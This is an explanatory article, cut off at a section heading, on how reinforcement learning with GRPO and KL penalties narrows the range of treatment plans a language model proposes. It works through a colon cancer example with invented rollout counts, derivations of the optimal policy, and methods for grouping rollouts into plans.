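# Loss of plan diversity after reinforcement learning: measuring how a tuned policy concentrates on a few plans

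## Rollouts, plans and what it means for a policy to concentrate

Reinforcement learning often reduces plan diversity in language models, meaning that a model proposes fewer distinct plans when asked the same question many times. Before this training, forty requests for a treatment plan for one cancer patient might produce five different treatments. Afterward, nearly all forty answers may propose the same one. This change is easy to overlook because a user normally asks only once, and a single answer doesn't show the other plans the model could have produced. It matters for safety when the plan the model still proposes is one that professional guidelines advise against.

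### A model as a distribution over outputs

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a sampler draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and the model then computes the next step from the lengthened text. The step probabilities multiply. For an input $x$, the probability of a complete output $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ is

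$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

A *policy* is a model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs given an input. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing actions.

*Temperature*, written $T$, is a sampler setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before each draw. The sampler raises every token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would have probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the sampler picks the most likely token every time, and repeated requests return practically the same text however broad the underlying distribution is.

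The spread of a policy's answers depends on both the model and the sampler settings, so a comparison of two policies is fair only at the same settings. In *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026) sampled at temperature 0.6 during training, to get varied attempts at each case, and at temperature 0 when choosing which saved version of the model to keep. At temperature 0, repeated attempts at the same case would be nearly identical, whatever the model had learned.

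A *rollout* is one complete sampled output for an input, including any questions the model asks on the way. In the system that Chen and colleagues built from the records of 950 colon cancer patients, the model starts with a one-line summary of the patient. On each of its five turns, it can request items from the record, such as the tumour stage or a laboratory result, or end the rollout by recommending a first treatment. A retrieval program answers each request with the stored item closest in meaning. The program is deterministic, so the same request for the same patient always gets the same reply. All the differences between rollouts for one patient therefore come from the model's sampling, which makes this kind of set-up convenient for studying how much rollouts vary.

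Two rollouts almost never match word for word, so counting distinct texts doesn't measure how many plans a policy uses. A *plan* is the sequence of decisions in a rollout, such as requesting a test result or going ahead without it, regardless of wording. A *mode* is a plan that appears in a large share of rollouts, and *concentration* is how much the rollouts for one input fall on a few plans. These definitions depend on a workable rule for deciding when two rollouts contain the same plan, which is harder to write than it sounds.

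### What the training does

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model so that it assigns higher probability to example answers that people have written or selected. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces its own rollouts, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training raises the probability of rollouts that scored well. Developers often use both. Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic generative large language model for treatment planning of colorectal cancer*, first fine-tuned their model on question-and-answer pairs drawn from guidelines, on case reports and on 316 annotated patient cases, and then applied reinforcement learning. The *reference policy* is the model just before reinforcement learning, and it is the baseline for any claim that reinforcement learning reduced the variety of the model's plans. If the model was fine-tuned first,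 as theirs was, the reference policy may already have lost some variety.

Both groups used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each rollout against others for the same input. In Chen and colleagues' version, the current policy produces eight rollouts for one patient. A second language model acts as judge and marks each rollout from 0 to 5 on whether it gathered the right information, on the treatment it chose, and on the reasoning that connects them. The reward is the sum of these three marks, minus deductions for malformed requests and for running out of turns without a recommendation. GRPO then computes each rollout's *advantage* by subtracting the average reward of the eight from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes every token the policy wrote more probable if its rollout's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

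Suppose six of the eight rollouts earn 0.4 and two earn 0.8. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.17, so the two better rollouts each get an advantage of about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6. GRPO uses only differences within the group, so if all eight rollouts had earned the same reward, whether high or low, every advantage would be zero and the rewards would not change the policy.

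A clipping rule limits how much any one update can change the policy. The *KL penalty* discourages the policy from moving away from the reference policy. It is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Chen and colleagues gave this penalty a weight of 0.01. The training method doesn't require a single plan per patient, but in practice the spread of plans often shrinks because of how the reward and the penalty interact.

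### Other things that go by the name of diversity

Concentration is measured over the rollouts for a single input, for example by counting the distinct plans among forty rollouts for one patient. A model that recommends surgery every time for one patient and immunotherapy every time for another has no spread in this sense, even though its answers differ between patients. Conversely, a policy that picks at random between the same two drug regimens for every patient has spread for each of them but hardly adapts to any. Pooling one rollout from each of a thousand patients and looking only at the mix of treatments would not distinguish these two policies.

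Wording varies separately from both. Forty letters recommending the same drug can differ in length, tone and order of argument, and they would score as diverse on a measure that compares vocabulary. Two letters that differ only in the name of the drug would score as nearly identical, even though the patient would get a different drug.

### Guideline concordance

A plan is *guideline-concordant* if it follows the applicable professional guideline's recommendation for the case, and *guideline-discordant* if it departs from that recommendation. The label applies to a plan for a particular patient, under a particular guideline on a particular date, rather than to a drug.

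A discordant treatment is also not necessarily wrong. Lyu and colleagues cite a figure of about 25% for colorectal cancer patients whose first treatment was guideline-discordant. Some of those departures will have been mistakes and others considered judgements. Chen and colleagues rewarded agreement with what each patient's oncologist had documented rather than with published guidelines, because practice often deviates from guidelines for reasons particular to the patient. However, a reward built on past decisions also carries over any mistakes in them. Concordance is the more public standard because anyone can look up the guideline and check the label.

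Several plans are often acceptable for the same patient, because treatments involve trade-offs between effectiveness and side effects that patients and clinicians weigh differently. The oncologists who annotated cases with Lyu and colleagues recorded the therapy each patient received and, separately, every therapy that could reasonably have been considered. Different valid sequences of clinical judgements can also support the same answer, which Bhatt and Zitnik (2026) call "path multiplicity" in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*. They object to training against one annotated sequence per case because it penalises the other valid ones.

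### An invented patient with five plans

One invented patient is physically fit, has untreated colon cancer that has spread and that surgeons cannot remove, and has no medical reason to avoid immunotherapy. The tumour has *mismatch-repair deficiency*, meaning its cells have lost the machinery that corrects copying errors in DNA. Such tumours accumulate mutations that help the immune system recognise them. They respond poorly to chemotherapy but often very well to checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that block signals restraining the immune system. The deficiency is in the patient's record but not in the opening summary, so the model learns of it only by asking.

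Only about 4 to 6% of patients whose colorectal cancer has spread have this deficiency, according to Lee-Ying, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *Report from the 27th Annual Western Canadian Gastrointestinal Cancer Consensus Conference*. A model that assumes the tumour lacks the deficiency, without checking, will usually be right, but it is wrong for this patient.

The reference policy and two tuned versions of it, P and Q, each produced forty rollouts. Together, these rollouts follow five different plans. FOLFOX and FOLFIRI are standard chemotherapy combinations, and bevacizumab is an antibody that doctors often add to them.

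| Plan | Decisions | Label | Reference | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Asks, then pembrolizumab | Concordant | 14 | 35 | 3 |
| B | Asks, then nivolumab plus ipilimumab | Concordant | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| C | Asks, then chemotherapy | Discordant | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | Does not ask; FOLFOX plus bevacizumab | Discordant | 10 | 1 | 35 |
| E | Does not ask; FOLFIRI | Discordant | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The counts are invented, but the labels follow a current guideline. *Eastern Canadian Gastrointestinal Cancer Consensus Conference 2025* (Ahmed, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) recommends a checkpoint inhibitor over chemotherapy as first treatment for patients like this one, unless there is a medical reason against it. Both pembrolizumab alone and nivolumab with ipilimumab are listed as appropriate. The guideline also recommends having the mismatch-repair result before the first oncology consultation, so D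 and E go wrong before the choice of drugs, because the model doesn't ask for that result. In C the model has the result and still picks chemotherapy. If the patient had received an organ transplant or had a serious autoimmune disease, the same guideline would direct doctors to chemotherapy, and C would be concordant.

The evidence against chemotherapy for this patient is strong. In a trial that Lee-Ying and colleagues review, patients with such tumours lived for a median of 77.5 months if they started on pembrolizumab, against 36.7 months if they started on chemotherapy. In another, 72% of previously untreated patients with laboratory-confirmed deficiency were alive without progression two years after starting nivolumab plus ipilimumab, against 14% on chemotherapy.

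The evidence for choosing between A and B is thinner. Neither trial compared pembrolizumab with the two-drug combination, and guidelines rank the two somewhat differently. Ahmed and colleagues prefer the combination on the basis of expert opinion, but leave the choice to a discussion of side effects, likely response and the patient's other illnesses. Lee-Ying and colleagues reserve single-drug treatment for selected patients who decline the combination or are unsuited to it. OncoDaily's *ESMO 2026 Guideline*, a summary of the European Society for Medical Oncology's guideline of April 2026, also ranks the combination first, with pembrolizumab as the alternative. A strict scorer using the western Canadian statement might hesitate over plan A for a fit patient, but A is plainly acceptable under the eastern Canadian one.

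Other documents would change the labels further. NICE's *Nivolumab plus ipilimumab for untreated unresectable or metastatic colorectal cancer*, the guidance that secured funding for the combination in England, describes the usual treatment for these patients as pembrolizumab or chemotherapy. Someone who took that description of existing practice as the standard would have little reason to fault plan C. The set of acceptable plans also changes over time. NRG Oncology's *Combination Immunotherapy and Chemotherapy Improves Progression-Free Survival* (2026) reports a trial in which adding chemotherapy and bevacizumab to the checkpoint inhibitor atezolizumab cut the risk of progression or death by 58% compared with atezolizumab alone. That result doesn't support C, D or E, which contain no immunotherapy, but a later guideline could well add a sixth plan to the acceptable ones. A discordance label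 therefore needs to include the name and date of the guideline used.

Doctors also differ in the treatments they choose. OncoDaily's *MSI-H mCRC at ASCO 2026* describes 561 patients with metastatic tumours of essentially this type, all treated with checkpoint inhibitors. The first checkpoint inhibitor treatment was pembrolizumab for 70.2% of them, ipilimumab plus nivolumab for 16.6% and nivolumab alone for 10.9%. These are different patients with different doctors, so the figures measure variety across inputs and can't be used directly as a target for how forty rollouts on one patient should divide.

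### Why concentration is not a fault in itself

A policy that always asked about mismatch repair and then always recommended a concordant treatment could be maximally concentrated, and few oncologists would object. When a question has only one right answer, any spread in a policy's answers means that some of them are wrong. The reference policy's variety is not especially valuable either, since it includes three plans that the guideline advises against, and P has nearly eliminated them.

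However, P now produces plan B, which all three guideline bodies favour at least slightly, less often. A doctor who requested several rollouts to see the options would probably find pembrolizumab in almost all of them. This matters when the doctor wants to discuss choices with a patient, though it may not when the doctor wants a single recommendation.

Q is the dangerous policy because it nearly always starts chemotherapy without asking about the tumour, whereas P nearly always asks. Sorted from largest to smallest, the rollout counts for both policies are 35, 3, 1, 1 and 0. Any measure that uses only the number of rollouts on each plan, and ignores which plan it is, therefore gives P and Q the same value.

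## How reinforcement learning narrows the spread of plans

For the invented patient, the reference policy produced its most common plan in 14 of 40 rollouts, while P and Q each produced one plan 35 times. Training can cause this concentration even when the reward doesn't favour repeating a plan. The trade-off between reward and KL penalty turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. Gradient updates tend to reinforce whichever good plan is already common, and GRPO learns only from the plans sampled in a group of rollouts. One acceptable plan may also receive a higher reward than another for reasons unrelated to the patient.

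### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single input, let $r(y)$ be the reward for output $y$ and $\beta$ the weight of the KL penalty. Training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

which is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference policy. The probabilities must sum to one, so the derivation adds a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ for that constraint and sets the derivative for each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

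$$r(y) - \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right] - \mu = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives the best policy,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective is strictly concave, so there is no other maximum. In the ratio of two outputs $a$ and $b$, $Z$ cancels:

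$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right).$$

A reward gap of $\Delta r$ therefore multiplies the odds by $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$. Suppose two plans start out equally likely and one earns 0.1 more than the other. The best policy chooses the better plan 73% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$ and over 99% of the time with $\beta = 0.02$. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that at common settings the objective itself specifies a narrow distribution. If so, a better optimiser would only reach that distribution more reliably.

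Plans that earn the same reward keep the ratio they had under the reference policy, whatever the value of $\beta$. If plans A and B for the invented patient earned the same reward, their ratio would stay at 14 to 6 even after the other three plans had vanished. To reach P's ratio of 35 to 3, A must earn about $1.6\beta$ more than B. Chen and colleagues used $\beta = 0.01$, which makes the difference 0.016, or about a quarter of one mark on their fifteen-mark scale.

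A small difference in reward also separates the safe policy from the dangerous one. Plan A must earn 0.032 more than D to produce P's ratio of A to D, and D must earn 0.028 more than A to produce Q's. So a change of less than one mark in their relative reward takes the policy from nearly always asking about mismatch repair to almost never asking. GRPO rescales rewards before using them, so these numbers show how sensitive the formula is but don't predict any particular run.

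The formula applies to complete texts, and a plan's share is the sum over all the texts that express it. The relative shares of two plans can therefore change even if their average rewards are equal. With $\beta = 0.01$, suppose every rollout of one plan scores 0.80, while half the rollouts of another score 0.75 and half score 0.85. The more variable plan's odds relative to the other rise about 74-fold, because the exponential gives much more weight to the best-scoring texts. A judge could cause this by accident if its scores are noisier for one plan than for another and depend consistently on wording.

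At the same optimum, every action that the reference policy might take keeps some probability, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. But that probability can be one in a million, and a doctor who requests forty rollouts will almost certainly not see a plan that rare.

A weak penalty does little to stop a policy from dropping a plan. If the reference policy splits evenly between two plans, dropping one entirely incurs a penalty of only $\beta \ln 2$, which is 0.007 at $\beta = 0.01$. The penalty is small because it uses the *reverse KL* divergence, which averages over what the tuned policy still produces. The *forward KL* averages over what the reference policy produced, so it grows without limit as a plan disappears. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both while raising $\beta$. The reverse KL fell sharply but the forward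 KL fell much more slowly, a sign that the policy was still losing some of the reference policy's modes.

Raising $\beta$ can also limit accuracy. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a weight of 0.04 delayed the collapse of GRPO training on mathematics but gave substantially lower accuracy than the paper's proposed method. Another option is to change the kind of penalty. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) criticise the field's reliance on reverse KL and report that penalties for dropping modes improved both single-attempt accuracy and pass@k. GX-Chen and colleagues are more sceptical of forward KL, and show that adding it as a penalty defines a different optimum, which need not cover every mode. The two results are compatible because GX-Chen's concerns the optimum, while Li and Zhou's comes from finite training runs.

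GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. Under the odds formula, a rare good output becomes as likely as a common one if it receives a bonus of $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of their reference probabilities, or about $0.85\beta$ for plan B relative to plan A. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*), adds such bonuses only to outputs that already score well, so it depends on the reward to identify the good plans correctly.

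All of this assumes that the model can represent $\pi^*$ and that training reaches it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines what happens when the model can't represent the ideal distribution. Suppose the reference policy splits 70 to 30 between A and B, and one in thirty of its B rollouts contains a dosing error that earns a reward of zero instead of one. A fully flexible model would remove only the faulty rollouts and leave B at about 29%. A model that can't separate faulty B rollouts from sound ones can only make B as a whole less likely, and at $\beta = 0.01$ the objective is highest when B falls to about 1.5%. Actual runs may also approach a slightly different policy, because the estimate of the KL divergence commonly used in GRPO gives a biased gradient for the objective above, as Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) note in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*.

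### How gradient steps favour the common plan

Many runs stop well short of the optimum, and some have no KL penalty at all, so the route that training takes matters too. Consider a *softmax* policy that chooses directly among a few plans. Each plan has a score $z_i$, called a logit, and its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Without a penalty, the objective is the mean reward $\bar r = \sum_j p_j r_j$. Raising $z_i$ changes $p_i$ at the rate $p_i(1-p_i)$ and every other $p_j$ at the rate $-p_i p_j$. Adding up the effects on the mean reward gives a gradient of $p_i(r_i - \bar r)$, so a step of size $\eta$ moves each logit by

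$$\Delta z_i = \eta\, p_i\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

If three plans have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 1 and 0, the mean reward is 0.8, and the logits move by $+0.10\eta$, $+0.06\eta$ and $-0.16\eta$. The two good plans earn the same reward, but the logit of the more common one rises more. Training by sampling has the same tendency, because it reinforces more common plans more often.

The lead keeps growing if training continues in very small steps. The good plans are at about 78% and 21% when the bad plan has fallen to 1%, and at about 90% and 10% when it has fallen to 0.1%. The KL optimum would have kept their original ratio of 5 to 3. With a KL penalty, the update replaces $r_i$ with $r_i - \beta\ln(p_i/\pi_{\text{ref},i})$, which lowers the effective reward of a plan that exceeds its reference share and so pulls the ratio back.

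Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same rule for the ratio of two outcomes. Their argument that collapse is inevitable holds for the ordinary softmax gradient without a penalty, but they go too far in extending it to any exploration strategy, regularisation or optimisation algorithm. A KL penalty changes the objective so that, at its optimum, equally good plans keep their reference ratio. The *natural policy gradient*, which corrects for how the parameters describe the distribution, moves each logit by $\eta(r_i - \bar r)$ without the factor $p_i$, so the ratio between equally rewarded plans doesn't change.

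Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the estimated probability of its outcome, which cancels the advantage that common outcomes have in training. Training then has a stationary point where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. This suits tasks where all high-scoring answers are welcome, but is less suitable for treatment planning because a discordant plan that earns 0.4 in partial credit would still be half as likely as a concordant plan that earns 0.8.

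A common plan can also gain probability faster than a better but rarer one for a while. Suppose a plan with probability 0.5 gets a reward of 0.9, a rarer plan with probability 0.05 gets 1, and the remaining plans get 0. The common plan's logit rises eight times as fast. With exact gradients the better plan would eventually overtake it, but a real run may stop before then or almost never sample the better plan.

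In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove that plan diversity can keep falling even after every answer is correct. They treat planning as finding a path through a network, with a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise. Their proof assumes that training uses this raw reward without subtracting an average. Training then reinforces each correct path whenever the model samples it, and these random updates on average move the policy further from an even spread over the correct steps. In their small test model, the policy ended with one path for each pair of endpoints. GRPO subtracts the group average, so a group of rollouts that are all correct produces no such update.

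The same work describes *Q-learning*, a method that keeps the alternatives. It trains the model to predict the value of each possible step instead of directly reinforcing the steps it sampled. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, when individual steps are rewarded, all the valid next steps converge to the same score, so training does not favor one over the others. Their version of Q-learning failed when only the final outcome was rewarded.

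### When entropy falls and when it rises

Researchers often monitor this narrowing through *policy entropy*, usually the average over tokens of $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all the options are equally likely. For a small natural-gradient step, *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives the approximation

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ln \pi(y),\, A(y)\big),$$

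where $A(y)$ is the advantage, here the reward minus the policy's average reward. Entropy falls when the outputs that are already likely are also the better ones. In the three-plan example it falls by about $0.116\eta$. If the rewards are reversed, so that only the plan with probability 0.2 is right, entropy rises by the same amount. That rise is temporary, because entropy falls again once the formerly rare plan becomes dominant.

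Similar algebra shows that raising the logit of an option with probability $p$ lowers entropy if $p > e^{-H}$ and raises it if $p < e^{-H}$. For probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this threshold is about 0.36, so reinforcing the most common plan narrows the distribution, while reinforcing either of the others widens it. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) develops a similar theory for tokens, in which the change in entropy also depends on whether training rewards or penalises the token. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that entropy is easier to lose than to recover, because widening the distribution requires low-probability samples or a stronger correction.

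A policy that is already mostly right should therefore narrow quickly, while one whose common answers are mostly wrong may first become more varied. This could help explain why some published results show entropy falling and others show it rising. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) found that GRPO lowered entropy in a small model trained on school arithmetic, but they cite work by Kim and colleagues in which GRPO raised token entropy in two larger models. They consider the question unsettled because the models and task difficulty differed.

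The clipping rule also affects entropy. When a token has a positive advantage, GRPO stops raising its probability once it exceeds the old value by more than a set fraction, typically 20%. A token at 1% can rise only to about 1.2% before the limit applies, while a token at 90% never reaches its limit because that would be above 100%. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) raised the upper limit to 28% while training a mathematics model, and entropy rose instead of collapsing. In another run, they added an entropy bonus whenever entropy dropped below its starting level. Accuracy on a competition benchmark ended higher than without the bonus, which is good evidence that at least some of the usual entropy loss is unnecessary. Entropy fell further when the training data was less varied. It also fell further with more updates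 per batch of rollouts at the standard clipping limit.

Token entropy measures plan diversity only indirectly. It can fall because a model's phrasing has become more predictable, even if the model still produces all the same plans. A model can also lose several plans through a change at a single token, the one that determines whether it asks a question.

### What GRPO can and cannot learn from a group

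For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the GRPO advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

A plan that doesn't appear in the group gets no direct credit, however good it is. In a group of eight, a plan with a 15% share is absent 27% of the time, and one with a 1% share is absent 92% of the time. In the simple softmax policy, an absent plan's logit doesn't change, because the advantages sum to zero, so their effects on it cancel. Its probability changes only when the other plans' logits change. In a neural network, updates from other plans and other patients can also change the absent plan's logit through shared parameters.

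Song and colleagues observed this carry-over in mathematics, where the narrowing spread from questions the model could solve to questions it had never solved. Every rollout on an unsolved question gets a reward of zero, so these questions contribute no reward gradient. Yet during training the model produced fewer distinct answers to them than the starting model did with the same number of samples.

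Something similar could produce policy Q. Mismatch-repair deficiency is rare, so if the reward for asking about it is small, rollouts that recommend chemotherapy without asking will score well for most patients. The policy can then learn to do the same for patients for whom this is wrong. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a high score for the drug recommendation also reinforces the decision not to ask.

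Rath and colleagues trained only on problems that the starting model solved between one and seven times out of eight. They did this to limit the number of groups with identical rewards, where every advantage is zero. A concentrated policy often produces such groups. If all eight rollouts follow plan D and earn the same reward, the reward does not push the policy towards plan A. The KL penalty still applies, however, and can slowly restore some of the reference policy's spread.

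Dividing by the standard deviation has the opposite effect on groups that are almost uniform. If one rollout in eight scores higher than the other seven, its advantage is +2.65 and theirs are −0.38, whether the gap is 0.4 or 0.01. A trivial preference in the judge can therefore change the policy as much as a real clinical difference. Some versions of GRPO omit the division, but Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO* that omitting it did not improve convergence in their tests.

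Liu and colleagues were concerned with rewards that have several components. GRPO adds the components together before normalising, so it can't distinguish two rollouts with the same total. Their method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), normalises each component $k$ separately and then adds the results:

$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{r_{k,i} - \operatorname{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\operatorname{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}.$$

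A final step rescales these advantages across the whole training batch. The table shows four invented rollouts, scored as in Chen and colleagues' system, all with the same reasoning score. The GDPO column shows the advantages before that rescaling.

| Rollout | Information mark | Drug mark | Total | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0 | +0.78 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 | −0.78 |
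| 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | −1.41 | −1.26 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | +1.41 | +1.26 |

GRPO treats rollouts 1 and 2 the same. GDPO distinguishes between them, but in this group it reinforces the one with the worse drug choice. The information marks vary less than the drug marks, so dividing by their standard deviation gives each information mark more weight. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) describes this amplification as useful for rare but consistent signals such as safety violations. It is less useful when the low-variance component is minor.

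*BalCapRL* (2026) proves that GRPO discards differences between rewards with the same sum and that normalising each component separately generally keeps them. Liu and colleagues give one exception, in which three rollouts score 1, 1, 0 on one component and 0, 0, 1 on another. Each component has non-zero advantages, but with equal weights they cancel when added, so GDPO gives no more signal than GRPO. GDPO also has no term that rewards variety. It changes which rollouts gain probability, which could either preserve a second plan or eliminate it sooner.

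### Rewards that prefer one good plan to another

Scoring against a single reference answer can create a reward gap between two acceptable plans. In Chen and colleagues' scoring, exact agreement with the documented treatment gets the highest drug mark, while a clinically equivalent alternative may get "substantial credit". If the alternative loses one mark out of five, the gap in total reward is 0.067, and at $\beta = 0.01$ the optimum formula multiplies the odds of the documented treatment over the alternative by nearly 800. If the patient's oncologist had chosen pembrolizumab, the odds of plan A over plan B would be about 1,800 to 1.

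Variation between doctors reduces this effect only slightly. Of the patients in OncoDaily's account who received either pembrolizumab or the two-drug combination, about 81% received pembrolizumab. If training cases had the same mix and the model couldn't tell which option each case's doctor had preferred, A would get an average drug mark of 4.81 and B 4.19. That gap still multiplies A's odds by about sixty, so a policy that maximises this reward recommends the majority's choice almost every time.

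Supervised fine-tuning on the same records would aim to reproduce the 81 to 19 split. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) prove in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that as a model approaches the distribution of its training examples, the chance that two of its answers match must approach the chance that two answers in the examples match. With limited data, the model can still be too narrow or too varied. On programming tasks, some of their starting models were less varied than humans and others were more varied, and fine-tuning moved both groups towards the human level. The guarantee applies only to the distribution of the examples, so a model trained on one doctor's records would learn that doctor's narrow range.

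Human ratings can introduce a gap of another kind. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters have a *typicality bias*, a preference for familiar and predictable text. They model the reward as

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \varepsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer, $\alpha$ the strength of the bias and $\varepsilon$ noise. Leaving out the noise and substituting this reward into the KL optimum gives

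$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Equally good answers no longer keep their reference ratio. If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, the exponent is 3, and a split of 70 to 30 becomes about 93 to 7. This is close to the ratio of A to B in policy P, and it arises without any difference in quality between the two plans.

To test for the bias, *Verbalized Sampling* compares 6,874 pairs of answers from the HelpSteer dataset that had the same rating for correctness but could differ in overall helpfulness. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, with estimates for $\alpha$ of 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which base model was used to measure typicality. This is strong evidence of an association, but it doesn't show that the preference is always a mistake, since equally correct answers can differ in clarity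 and familiar wording may be easier to use. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total log-probability of the text, so inserting 0.57 into the exponent would not predict how far a policy narrows.

The argument applies to treatment plans only if raters, or a reward model trained on their ratings, give higher scores to familiar treatments as well as to familiar phrasing. If they do, the bias favours the treatments to which the reference policy already assigns the highest probability. For a tumour type whose recommended treatment has changed in recent years, the favoured treatment may be the older regimen.

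## Deciding when two outputs are the same plan

In the table for the invented patient, 120 rollouts are sorted into five plans, but another sorting rule would give different counts for the same texts. Reinforcement learning also changes how a model writes, so a rule that depends on wording can show a loss of plans when only the model's style has changed.

### From raw text to a label

Suppose one rollout contains a request for "MSI status" and ends with a letter recommending "Keytruda 200 mg every three weeks". A program or a second language model first extracts the decisions, which here are the question asked, the drug and the dose. Normalisation then replaces synonyms with one standard name, so Keytruda, a brand name, becomes pembrolizumab. Microsatellite instability (MSI) is a change in a tumour's DNA caused by mismatch-repair deficiency, so asking for either result counts as the same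 question. The final label joins the decisions the analyst has chosen to count, for example "asked; pembrolizumab". In a system like Chen and colleagues', the analyst can label a question by the item the retrieval program returned, which avoids interpreting the request's wording.

Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, built a pipeline of this sort to audit mental health advice. They sent 285 prompts three times each to 41 models. A language model extracted every named intervention as written, and a fixed dictionary matched generic names, brand names and abbreviations to lists of known options. Only 40.2% of the extracted interventions matched. The rest included drug classes, support organisations and brand names missing from the dictionary. Two outputs that recommend the same drug could therefore count as different plans if one uses a missing brand name.

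Each response named about 14 interventions, so almost no two would have matched as complete sets. Flathers and colleagues instead reported how often models recommended each intervention. They counted neutral mentions as recommendations because a user may read them that way. A count of plans needs a stricter rule, such as recording only the treatment that the letter recommends first, so that a letter mentioning chemotherapy as a fallback doesn't count as recommending it.

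Rollouts that break off, or list options without choosing one, need their own category. If 10 of 40 rollouts contain no recommendation and 27 of the other 30 agree, the leading plan has 90% of the rollouts with a recommendation but only 68% of all rollouts. Lee (2026), *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions*, reported unclassifiable cases separately, including the intensity of resistance exercise in 17 of the 20 prescriptions that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for one scenario. A change during training in the share of rollouts without a clear plan can also look like a change in diversity. Rath and colleagues checked for this in their GRPO runs and found that the rate of cut-off answers barely changed and no answers failed on format.

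### Comparing fields

Under the most transparent grouping rule, two rollouts follow the same plan if every extracted field matches exactly. Anyone who reruns it on the same fields gets the same groups. The rule wrongly separates identical plans when the dictionary is missing entries, or when two letters list the same drugs in a different order and nobody has sorted them. It wrongly merges plans that differ in something no field records, such as a condition attached to the recommendation. Asking the model to fill in a form makes extraction easier, but the model may choose differently on a form than in free text.

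An *annotation function* produces the fields by asking a language model fixed questions about each text. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) labelled stories on eight attributes, including genre, location and the main character's name, using exactly one word for each. A one-word limit would merge "FOLFOX plus bevacizumab" with "FOLFOX". If the model can choose any word, it might also split one regimen in two, labelling it "FOLFOX" for one letter and "chemotherapy" for another. Restricting the model to a list of answers prevents most of these splits.

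Springer and colleagues measured diversity separately for each attribute and averaged the results. This suits stories, but it doesn't capture how decisions combine. Suppose half of a policy's rollouts ask about mismatch repair and recommend immunotherapy, while the other half skip the question and recommend chemotherapy. Another policy spreads its rollouts evenly over all four combinations. Each attribute splits 50 to 50 under both policies, so the averages are identical, but the first policy has two plans and the second has four. For plans, the attributes should therefore be combined into one label before counting.

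### Comparing meanings

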